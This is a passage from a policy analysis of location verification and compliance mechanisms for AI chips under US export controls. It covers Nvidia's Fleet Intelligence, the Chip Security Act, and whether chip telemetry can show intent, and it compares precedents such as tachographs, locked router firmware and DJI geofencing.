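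The service is mainly a tool for managing a data centre. As NVIDIA describes it, the operator installs a small program called an agent on its servers, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service. Converge Digest lists power use, temperature and network activity among the readings. The operator sees the readings and an inventory of its chips on a dashboard, and can set up email alerts. The agent can't change a server's settings, and Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can't switch a chip off.

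This should work well against accidental violations. If staff moved a rack to another country without checking its licence, the compliance office might notice the new location on the dashboard and report the breach before the regulator found it.

#### Which chips can prove what they are

Fleet Intelligence covers Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but Converge Digest reports that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips in several of the smuggling cases.

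For those chips, the service can list what the agent reports without a signed statement from each chip. The agent's code is public and the operator runs it, so a dishonest operator could presumably alter it to list H100s that had left the building. Falsely listing a Blackwell chip in this way should require the chip's private key. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend attestation to the older chips, and TRT World reported that the company was looking at ways to support them.

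#### Who sees the location

The operator sees the location, but accounts differ on how much Nvidia sees. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when its chips appear somewhere they are not allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published in November 2026, says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The US government gets the information through audits, in which a customer uses the service to show the Bureau of Industry and Security what chips it has and where.

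It is also unclear how the service establishes a location for an audit. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said how audits will verify location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) says the technical documentation describes grouping equipment by physical site or cloud environment. If the operator types in the site's name, an auditor learns only what the operator chose to enter, whereas a location based on timed replies would put a physical limit on where the chip could be.

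#### From optional to compulsory

Jacobs thought the service was unlikely to stop smuggling while it was optional, because a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, so the company can press them to enrol without a new law.

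On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid says the company gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

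Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is roughly 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, though not all of those chips are Nvidia's. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and placed 3.36 million in a mixed group of smaller companies and unknown owners.

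A location check becomes more useful when a regulator has a list of the chips that should respond. Seven of the eight international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such a registry. Without a registry, nobody would notice if 2,000 chips sold in March had still not responded by September, so a regulator couldn't ask why.

Site visits also depend on the customer's cooperation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after it could not inspect some shipments. Megaspeed is under US investigation and denies wrongdoing,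 and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, shortly after prosecutors announced the $2.5 billion server case. According to Asianet Newsable, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the charges as a reason to pass the bill.

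Sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the House's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

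On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the bill in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Bloomberg's Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed little. Congress had not yet published or passed the final package. The details below come from Huizenga's June text, so the final law could differ.

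#### What the bill would require

The bill would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study the possible methods and report to Congress, and 270 days to propose regulations. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to let someone reliably verify whether a chip had illegally gone to a "destination of concern", meaning any country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Commerce Secretary adds.

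The requirement would apply to AI chips and computers for data centres, mostly those classified under 3A090 and 4A090. It would not cover ordinary CPUs, network switches or any chips in the United States.

The name suggests a feature inside the chip, but the bill would accept several methods:

- **Inspections.** Someone regularly visits the approved site and counts the chips.
- **Company statements.** A US-headquartered company or another trusted firm regularly confirms that it can account for all the chips. The bill calls these statements "attestations", though no chip signs them.
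- **Timed replies.** A trusted landmark server checks the chip's location through secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods.** The Commerce Secretary can accept anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A company statement is acceptable only if the US company keeps secure, continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could meet this condition more easily than a company that sells servers to a local firm. The statement is still only as reliable as the people who make it, which is a concern if the allegations in the server case are true.

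An earlier version of the Act, which the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025, put more emphasis on location by requiring a mechanism that "permits location verification". Under the June 2026 text, an exporter could comply through inspections alone, without any change to the chip or its software. The Act could therefore become law without requiring a hardware-enabled mechanism.

#### What happens when a check fails

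The June text handles slow replies better than a simple pass-or-fail test would. The final regulations could require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails "to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden place, but only after the exporter has had a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. Reports would also cover evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a location.

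A failed check would therefore start an inquiry without establishing a violation. But if the rule covered a million chips and 0.5 per cent remained unconfirmed after each quarterly check, the bureau would receive reports on 5,000 chips every quarter. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assessed the committee's March version, the Congressional Budget Office expected the bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also have to write regulations and process licences.

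The bill would let the Commerce Department keep a registry of each chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. Breaking the new rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. Exporters would presumably still be strictly liable for civil penalties, so they could be penalized even for an honest mistake in running the checks.

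#### Kill switches and geofencing

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing limits what a chip can do outside an approved area. The June text states that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require either one, or any other mechanism that might hinder how a chip works. It also does not direct the Secretary to require a location feature that needs physical changes to hardware.

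The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That goes further than the June text, which tells the Secretary that the Act does not call for a kill switch but does not ban one. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and the text preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. Still, no regulation based on this Act alone should make a chip stop working because it failed a location check.

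Two years after the bill became law, the department would have to study better protection against tampering, including how much it would cost someone to defeat the protection on a large scale, and could then require improvements. It could also waive the whole requirement if the location checks put American companies at too great a disadvantage and enough competing foreign chips were available without them. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

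### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. In July 2025, the association and other trade groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the companies' position is circular, because they want proof that the technology works at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. It also quotes Nvidia calling location software "technically feasible to develop". Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives privately said they could comply but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on some customers weakens the argument that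 tracking is impossible, but it also supports the argument that a law is unnecessary.

The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software are good evidence that a chip can report its location, but the trade groups are right that this doesn't show how a worldwide system would perform. The June text gives the groups some of what they wanted, with a study before the regulations and a requirement to use only methods that are already feasible.

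The trade groups also said that many data centres have no outside network connection, so they could not answer a timed challenge. Supporters point out that those sites could use inspections or company statements instead. This solves the problem for lawful operators but gives dishonest operators a reason to claim that their sites must stay offline. The bill would let the department require different methods for different regions and companies, so it could refuse such claims where smuggling is common.

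Other critics worry mainly about how foreign customers will see the technology. The DQIndia opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology. Chinese regulators have already asked Nvidia whether tracking features could serve as backdoors.

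Supporters reply that a timed check reveals nothing about the data or models on a chip, and that operators already collect more sensitive information, such as power use. They also expect better tracking to allow more exports. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga, who proposed the conditional export controls described earlier, says verification lets the government "have [its] cake and eat it too". The June text asks the department to recommend possible ways to relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms, but doesn't promise that they will be relaxed.

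Some of the bill's supporters have a financial interest in it. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that location verification would probably become the main way of complying. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it could gain from the requirement.

Even perfect location data wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was getting around the export controls by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. Because the chips stay in Malaysia, they would respond to the landmark server within a few milliseconds and pass the check. The Commerce Department addressed remote access in a separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Enforcing that rule requires information about customers, which a timed signal can't provide.

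### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Chip Security Act would help the government find a diverted chip but would not stop anyone from using it. Infobae reports that Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The bill would make the time-limited licensing he called for earlier a legal requirement. Its chances of passing should improve in January, when his party takes control of the House.

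Under the Chip Security Act, a slow reply to a location check could lead to a repair, a second test or a report. If a licensing law required chips to prove their location to renew their licences, a network fault that outlasted those licences could shut down a lawful data centre. A long grace period would protect honest operators, but it would also let smugglers use the chips for just as long.

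## Can a regulator infer intent from what a chip reports?

A regulator who finds AI chips running where no licence allows them knows that someone has broken a rule, but not whether anyone meant to. One argument for building compliance into chips is that it would help answer that question as well as prevent accidents. It runs as follows:

1. Without a safeguard, mistakes and evasion look alike. A rack of chips in the wrong country gives the same readings whether a shipping clerk misread a licence or the owner smuggled the rack there.
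2. A safeguard stops most people who did not mean to break the rule. If the chips won't restart after a move without a new licence, the clerk's mistake ends with an error message.
3. The safeguard stops fewer of the people who did mean to break the rule, because they will spend time and money getting round it.
4. Most of the violations that still happen are therefore deliberate, so a violation is itself evidence of intent.

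People reason the same way about locked doors. A stranger in a storeroom may have wandered in if the door was open, but probably not if they had to pick the lock.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to this argument, it gives

odds with the safeguard = odds without it × (share of deliberate violations that get past it ÷ share of accidental violations that get past it)

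where "odds" means the odds that a given violation is deliberate.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a year without the safeguard there are 100 accidental violations and 5 deliberate ones, so about 5 per cent are deliberate. The safeguard then stops 99 of the accidents but only 1 of the deliberate violations. Deliberate violations are therefore 80 times as likely as accidents to get past it (0.8 against 0.01). This raises the odds that a violation is deliberate from 1:20 to 4:1, so 80 per cent of the remaining violations are deliberate.

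Almost all of this change comes from removing accidents. If the safeguard stopped 90 accidents instead of 99, 10 would remain alongside the 4 deliberate violations, and only 29 per cent of violations would be deliberate.

The regulator, however, sees alerts rather than the violations themselves, and some alerts come from broken equipment or a bad network connection. If the safeguard also produces 50 false alarms a year, only 4 of the 55 alerts (7 per cent) are deliberate violations, which is hardly better than having no safeguard.

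Even a low error rate can produce 50 false alarms a year. Checking 10,000 chips once a month means 120,000 checks a year, so 50 false alarms is one error in every 2,400 checks. For at least half of the alerts to come from deliberate violations, there could be no more than three false alarms a year, or one in every 40,000 checks.

The calculation also assumes that every deliberate violation triggers an alert. If three of the four evaders hid their violations completely, the regulator would see 52 alerts, only one of them from a deliberate violation. Those three would probably be the most capable evaders.

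Another weakness is that someone can work hard to bypass a safeguard without intending to break the underlying rule. An engineer whose chips keep stopping because of a faulty location check might disable the check to finish a lawful job. This doesn't show that the engineer intended to move chips illegally. Safeguards are also better at preventing slips than correcting mistaken beliefs, so the remaining accidental violations will often involve people who misread the law.

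No published study has tested whether a regulator can infer intent from what an AI chip reports. Nobody has built the leading designs for on-chip metering, and Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers false alarms in its assessment of more than 20 ways to check compliance, but it relies on existing literature and 18 expert interviews rather than trials. The number of accidental violations is also unknown.

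A cloud provider could run a useful trial with existing chips. For a year, it would apply a location check to its own data centres and investigate every alert, while a hired team attempted a known number of evasions. This would measure the false-alarm rate and the share of evasions caught. It would be less useful for estimating how often real customers try to cheat, because they would know about the trial.

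### Ranking the signals

Some alerts are much better evidence of intent than others. The table lists five kinds, from weakest to strongest. The order is based on reasoning about what could cause each one, because nobody has measured how often the innocent causes occur.

| Signal | Innocent explanations | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Missed check-in | Network failure, power cut, repair, storage | Neighbouring chips reply normally and there is no repair record |
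| Expired licence | Late paperwork, resale to an unregistered owner, a fault at the licensing office | The chip goes on computing after the licence ends |
| Broken seal | Repair, damage in transit, a customs search | Tool marks around the security processor |
| Altered firmware | An approved update missing from the regulator's list, an intruder on the operator's systems | Changes that disable the check and nothing else |
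| Repeated override after a warning | Habit, a faulty warning, an honest misreading of the rule, a stolen password | A false reason entered for the override |

A missed check-in is weak evidence, as any failure between the chip and the server can cause it. An expired licence may not indicate a violation, because a working chip would have stopped or slowed down when the licence ended. If the chip kept running at full speed, either its meter failed or someone defeated it.

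A broken seal shows that someone or something disturbed the enclosure, but not what happened inside. Technicians routinely open servers, so the regulator would need to check the break against repair records made at the time.

Firmware is harder to change by accident, because secure boot rejects software without the manufacturer's signature. If a chip reports an unfamiliar firmware version, the regulator should first check whether that version has a valid signature. If it does, the regulator's list of known versions may be out of date. If the chip is running unsigned code, a skilled person probably installed it, but that person could be a criminal who broke in to use the company's computing power.

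An override is the best evidence of knowledge because someone saw a warning and went ahead. How much that person knew depends on the warning's wording. An engineer can learn almost nothing from "Error 41", while "This chip has no licence to operate in Thailand" states the problem. One override after that message could still be a misunderstanding, but five overrides after the compliance office has explained the rule would be hard to explain by ignorance, unless someone else was using the engineer's password.

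Weak signals can together give stronger evidence of intent if they have unrelated causes. Suppose inspectors follow up the 55 alerts in the example and find broken seals in 3 of the 4 deliberate cases and 1 of the 51 innocent ones. The probability that an alert is deliberate then rises from 7 per cent to 75 per cent when the seal is also broken. But a single repair can both take a chip offline and break its seal, and a regulator who treated those signals as independent would count the repair twice.

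*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an inspecting body with ambiguous evidence should start by asking for clarification. It could then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. Asking first suits weak signals such as a missed check-in, which an honest operator can usually explain with a phone call and a repair record.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that avoids the question of intent. If the verification body can't get enough assurance that hardware isn't being misused, the owner has to switch it off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that it stays off. The body doesn't have to decide whether the owner was dishonest or merely had bad equipment, so an honest owner with bad equipment also loses the use of its chips.

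### Tamper evidence and nuclear inspections

Ansari argues that chips should meet a standard of tamper evidence, and compares this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear facilities. The agency keeps accounts of declared material and uses site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. These make it likely that the agency will detect a country diverting uranium, though they can't make diversion physically impossible.

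A government with a good laboratory might be able to alter its own chips, but the work should leave traces. Inspectors could find them by examining the chip, cutting a sample open to look at its layers, or checking the chips on site against the registry.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof chip as a tamper-evident chip with built-in enforcement, because opening the enclosure destroys the chip. Destroying the chip prevents misuse but can make intent harder to establish. A clumsy repair and an attack could leave the same damage, and a chip that has erased its keys can no longer sign its log. If the chip survives with a broken seal, inspectors can still query it and compare its log with other records.

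Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for random inspections unless the chips are also tamper-proof. The paper also counts switching off an optional security feature as tampering, so doing this should leave a trace too.

Suppose a company has altered 50 of its 10,000 chips. Inspectors who examine 100 chips at random have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, and those who examine 500 have a 92 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne point out that a company could tamper with a small number of devices and report them as "lost". If the 50 altered chips were missing during the inspection, inspectors would find nothing even if they examined all the others. The regulator would have to treat an unusual number of lost chips as a possible sign of tampering, which requires knowing how many chips honest companies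 lose.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that a data centre holds no physical traces that distinguish permitted computation from prohibited computation. The regulator therefore has to rely on the chip's log for evidence of what the chip did, and an intact seal is only a reason to trust that log. Ansari adds that nuclear material, unlike chips, is radioactive and can be detected at borders.

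### What the records would have to show in court

Suppose a government accuses a company of knowingly running 5,000 chips at an unlicensed site, and its main evidence is the chips' logs. It would need to establish that:

- the logs came from those chips, and nobody had copied their keys;
- the meters and clocks were accurate, with a known error rate;
- nobody had deleted or changed any entries;
- the chips had the correct version of the rule at the time;
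- a particular person made the decision, and not an intruder or an automatic program;
- that person knew what the rule required.

A well-designed chip could provide good evidence on the first four points. An independent audit would help, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for security equipment. The last two points usually require evidence from outside the chip, such as staff accounts, emails and witnesses.

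The government might need only the first four points for a civil export penalty, which doesn't depend on intent, but it would need all of them for a criminal conviction. Even the 80 per cent from the earlier example would leave a one in five chance that the violation was accidental, which is far too much doubt for a conviction. To raise the figure to 95 per cent, with no false alarms and the same four deliberate violations, the safeguard could let through no more than about one accident in 500. The figure would still describe the remaining violations as a group, but a court has to decide about one company, which may have a good explanation.

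The smuggling prosecutions described earlier rely heavily on documents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the $160 million Nvidia case, in which falsified shipping papers concealed where the chips were going. A chip's log could have shown that a processor was in China, but the false papers are better evidence of intent because someone had to write them. Gomes also argues that hardware mechanisms alone do not create accountability, and assigns the penalties for evasion to a separate layer of legal liability that covers suppliers, intermediaries and careless computing providers.

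When a cloud customer breaks a rule, the logs may not show whether the provider was involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring providers to report violations, which would help to find out. A provider should notice a violation on its own chips before an outside inspector does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the customer, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. This works only if the provider's monitoring would have revealed the violation, because a provider that the customer deceived would also stay silent.

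### Who holds the records

CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* draws on interviews with officials and companies about equipment that reports on its own use. Most of the officials thought licensing agencies lacked the staff and skills to analyse the data. One former official asked, "how do I know what all these 1s and 0s mean?" Interviewees in both groups preferred that the manufacturer receive and interpret the data and report anomalies to the government, which would decide what to do.

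This arrangement keeps most commercial data away from the government, but it relies on manufacturers to report their own customers. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) addressed this by requiring export-licence holders to report promptly once they had "credible information" of a problem, without first having to prove intent. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would keep the location data unless they had something to report, although the bill's June 2026 text also allows a government registry.

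If the operator holds the logs, it might delete incriminating entries. Sending the regulator a daily hash of the log, like the hashes of Shavit's training transcripts, would expose any later change. The operator could still falsify entries before computing the hash, so the chip would have to compute and sign it.

Regulators also have to decide how much to record. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who the verifiers would be and why anyone should trust them. They propose collecting only a few facts, such as whether training had passed a compute threshold, and excluding the training data. They expect companies to resist anyway, and cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI hired a private firm to break into the phone before a court could settle whether the government could compel Apple to help.

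Limiting collection protects privacy but makes intent harder to infer. The most useful entries for inferring intent concern people, such as who approved an override, what warning they saw and what reason they gave. Employees and foreign customers are also most likely to object to these entries. A reasonable compromise would be to keep them with the operator, protected by a hash, and require a legal order to open them.

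### When a clean record protects an evader

A careful evader will try to leave records that look innocent. Petrie and Aarne expect companies that want to evade domestic rules to favour methods they can deny if caught, such as exploiting a firmware flaw that could pass for an ordinary bug. They might also take advantage of ambiguous wording in the rule, or rearrange their clusters so the check misses them. They would probably involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew could become a whistleblower.

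Suppose 10 companies out of 1,000 are evading a rule and the chips expose five of them. If there are no false alarms, the other 995 companies have clean records, and five of those are evaders. A clean record is useful evidence because it lowers the chance that a company is evading the rule from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, but it doesn't prove innocence. If the regulator used to inspect companies at random and now visits only those with alerts, the five remaining evaders are less likely to be caught than before.

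Evaders can also keep some activity outside the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that someone hiding a violation will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch them. If declared chips are well monitored, they may buy undeclared ones. They may also keep each violation small enough to pass for statistical noise. Regulators would therefore need to keep inspecting some companies with clean records and keep protecting whistleblowers.

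A truthful record can contain a deliberate violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a company that openly declares an AI system it is running and hopes nobody notices that the system lacks a required approval. Openness usually counts in a company's favour, because people who know they are breaking a rule tend to hide it, but a company could exploit that assumption.

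### Whether compliance by design should earn a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions. CSIS suggests that exporters could receive a safe harbour, or "liability shield", if they voluntarily build monitoring technology into sensitive products. CSIS was mainly considering equipment such as machine tools and thought the package it studied wouldn't work inside finished chips, but the legal idea could apply to AI chips too. Huizenga's June text contains no safe harbour.

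There is a good case for some protection from penalties. Under strict liability, a company that pays for reliable, tamper-evident chips can owe a penalty for the same kind of accident as a competitor that spent nothing on them. A safe harbour would reward the investment and could make companies more willing to report faults, which regulators need to know about to estimate false-alarm rates.

Complete immunity for a clean record would be a mistake. It would give evaders more reason to fake the record, because defeating the check would gain them legal protection as well as the use of the chips. Companies would also have a reason to satisfy the check while ignoring other warnings, such as a customer whose building lacks the electricity to run the chips it ordered.

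A better rule would presume that a company acted in good faith unless the government showed otherwise. To qualify for this presumption, a company would have to keep its chips' security features working, accept random inspections and investigate alerts within a set time. If an accidental violation happened anyway, the company would owe a small civil penalty or none. It would lose this protection if the government showed that it had tampered with the chips, lied to an inspector or ignored other evidence of diversion.

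Before any chips are exported, the government could also reward exporters for including these features. CSIS thinks officials would most likely recommend monitoring technology without requiring it, and consider its presence when deciding whether to grant an export licence. This would give exporters a reason to include the technology, and the government could still penalise them for later violations.

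## What have compliance devices in other industries achieved?

Most of the checks proposed for AI chips have not been built, so nobody knows how they would perform. Devices in other industries have a longer record. EU lorries carry recorders that log drivers' hours, and makers of Wi-Fi routers lock the radios to lawful settings. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, used to block its drones from flying near airports. Nvidia once slowed its graphics cards when their owners mined cryptocurrency, and Volkswagen wrote engine software to cheat in emissions tests.

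### Tachographs in lorries

A tachograph is a device in a lorry or bus that records when the driver drives, rests and does other work. EU law requires one because tired drivers cause crashes and because hauliers who overwork their drivers can undercut those who don't. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), a driver may drive for 9 hours a day, or 10 hours twice a week, and must take 45 minutes of breaks after at most 4.5 hours at the wheel. The weekly limit is 56 hours, with no more than 90 hours in any two weeks.

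Drivers can easily lose track of rules like these, so a digital tachograph warns them shortly before the 4.5 hours run out. It doesn't stop the lorry if the driver carries on, but it records the breach, and an officer can read the record at the roadside or at the haulier's offices.

EU countries have to check at least 3 per cent of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 they checked 4.7 per cent, or 111.7 million days, according to the European Commission's latest report to the European Parliament. They found about 3.03 million offences, or 2.7 for every 100 days checked. In the previous two years they found 2.25 million.

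About half of these offences (51 per cent) were breaches of the limits on driving, breaks or rest. The others concerned the records or the recorder, such as missing driving data. Keeping good records is therefore a large part of the rule's burden on an honest haulier. The Commission thinks the many missing records at company offices point to difficulties in storing the data. That seems more like carelessness than fraud, although some hauliers might discard records to hide offences.

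Officers count faulty tachographs separately from manipulated or misused ones. Each category made up 6 per cent of the 1.53 million roadside offences, or roughly 90,000. Two years earlier, faults had made up 9 per cent and manipulation 4 per cent. The European Parliament's summary of an earlier report also mentions a rise in manipulation. A chip regulator would want to make a similar distinction between faults and evasion, which officers make for lorries after examining the vehicle.

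The figures don't measure how much manipulation officers miss. The number of offences per 100 days checked ranged from 0.08 in Latvia to 12.40 in Cyprus, a 155-fold difference that surely doesn't reflect driver behaviour alone. Romania checked 21.3 per cent of working days, by far the largest share, and found only 0.18 offences per 100 days, but it also reported having no equipment for analysing tachograph data. Across the EU, the number of devices for this analysis fell from about 13,000 to 8,336 in two years, and the number of officers trained to do it fell from 20,058 to 17,081. Governments have been losing the capacity to read the digital recorders that hauliers have paid for in most of the lorries on the road.

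Newer "smart" tachographs can send officers a remote signal of possible manipulation, which helps them choose which lorries to stop. EU law does not allow a fine based on that signal alone, so an officer still has to inspect the vehicle. Only 2 per cent of the vehicles stopped in 2021 and 2022 had a smart tachograph, and it is too early to tell from these figures whether the signal works.

### Locked firmware in Wi-Fi routers

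A router that transmits too strongly or on the wrong channel can interfere with other radio users. Legal limits differ between countries, so makers often sell the same hardware everywhere and use firmware to apply each country's limits. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the limits. It requires routers that share certain channels around 5 GHz with weather radar to switch channels when they detect radar.

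In March 2015, the FCC published security requirements meant to keep users from changing these radio settings. It did not object to people replacing the rest of a router's software. Many do so with open-source firmware, which volunteers write to add features or fix security flaws. But a maker can protect the radio settings by blocking all outside software, which takes less engineering than separating the radio controls from everything else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, overstated the effect when it said the policy had unintentionally locked open-source developers out of routers "entirely". Some makers kept their routers open. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) mentions that Asus said it would continue to support people who modify their routers.

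The Chinese router maker TP-Link was both too lax and too strict. It sold several models in the US that let users change the country setting. This could raise the transmission power above the US limit on certain restricted channels, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. A user could do this by mistake, or on purpose to get a stronger signal. The user's intent didn't matter to the FCC's case, because TP-Link broke the rules by selling routers that allowed it.

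TP-Link then fixed the fault by blocking all outside software. CommLawBlog (2016), a communications-law site, reports that the FCC said this went too far. In the August 2016 settlement, TP-Link paid $200,000, agreed to a compliance programme, and promised to work with open-source developers and Wi-Fi chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. CommLawBlog called that last promise novel. Techdirt points out that the settlement corrected the problem indirectly, because the excess power was in the 2.4 GHz band and the software requirements applied to 5 GHz.

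The FCC's head of enforcement said that makers have to protect the radio settings but that users are otherwise free to customise their routers, according to Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation*. A maker can protect the settings and still allow customisation if the radio limits sit in a separate component that checks its own software. The flexHEG design has a separate guarantee processor for the same reason. A chipmaker under pressure to meet a deadline might well do what TP-Link did first and refuse any software it hadn't approved. University researchers who write their own low-level programs for AI chips would then lose access because of a rule about export or training size.

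### Drones that refused to take off

DJI introduced its geofencing system, GEO, in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas and would not fly into them. Two years later, after a drone had crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament, Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was working with a mapping company to expand the system with temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. DJI planned to make the update mandatory for its drones in the US and Europe.

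No regulator had ordered DJI to build the system. The company says it did so to keep operators from "unintentionally flying in restricted airspace", at a time when few people knew the rules. A chip designed to prevent accidental violations would have the same aim. A drone that won't take off also gives its operator a signal that is hard to misunderstand.

DJI has since replaced the block with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. The change reached the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, in January 2024, then Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The United States and the rest of the EU followed in January 2025 (DJI, 2025).

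DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none had made geofencing compulsory. The block also delayed lawful flights. US pilots could get automated approval to fly near an airport within moments, but they still had to apply to DJI and wait for its staff to unlock the drone. DJI says the delays were worst for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI had also drawn its airport zones from an international standard that didn't always match the official US data, so some pilots were unsure where they could fly.

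These problems arise when someone other than the regulator runs the check and has to update it by hand to match the rule. An AI chip with a location lock would have the same problem if the Commerce Department approved a new site on Monday and the chipmaker didn't unlock the chip for that site until Friday. The Chip Security Act, as drafted in June, avoids this because it does not call for geofencing.

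There is little evidence on safety. DJI says the change in Europe brought "no evidence of increased risk" but gives no figures. It also says that Remote ID, a rule requiring drones to broadcast an identity code, like a number plate, makes enforcement much easier. The trade publication Commercial UAV News disagrees, because some versions of the technology have technical limits and many older drones probably don't comply.

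The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) linked the change to a collision near Los Angeles between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft. The collision happened on 9 January 2025, four days before the US update, so the update didn't cause it. A researcher could properly test the effect of removing the block by comparing reports of drones near airports in Germany and France, which lost it in early 2024, with reports from EU countries that kept it for another year.

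### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent on a graphics chip had a commercial purpose. In early 2021 gamers could hardly find Nvidia's new graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned it by running a hash function repeatedly, and their income depended on the hash rate, the number of times they ran the function per second. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the company would limit the hash rate of its next card, the RTX 3060, to help get it "in the hands of gamers".

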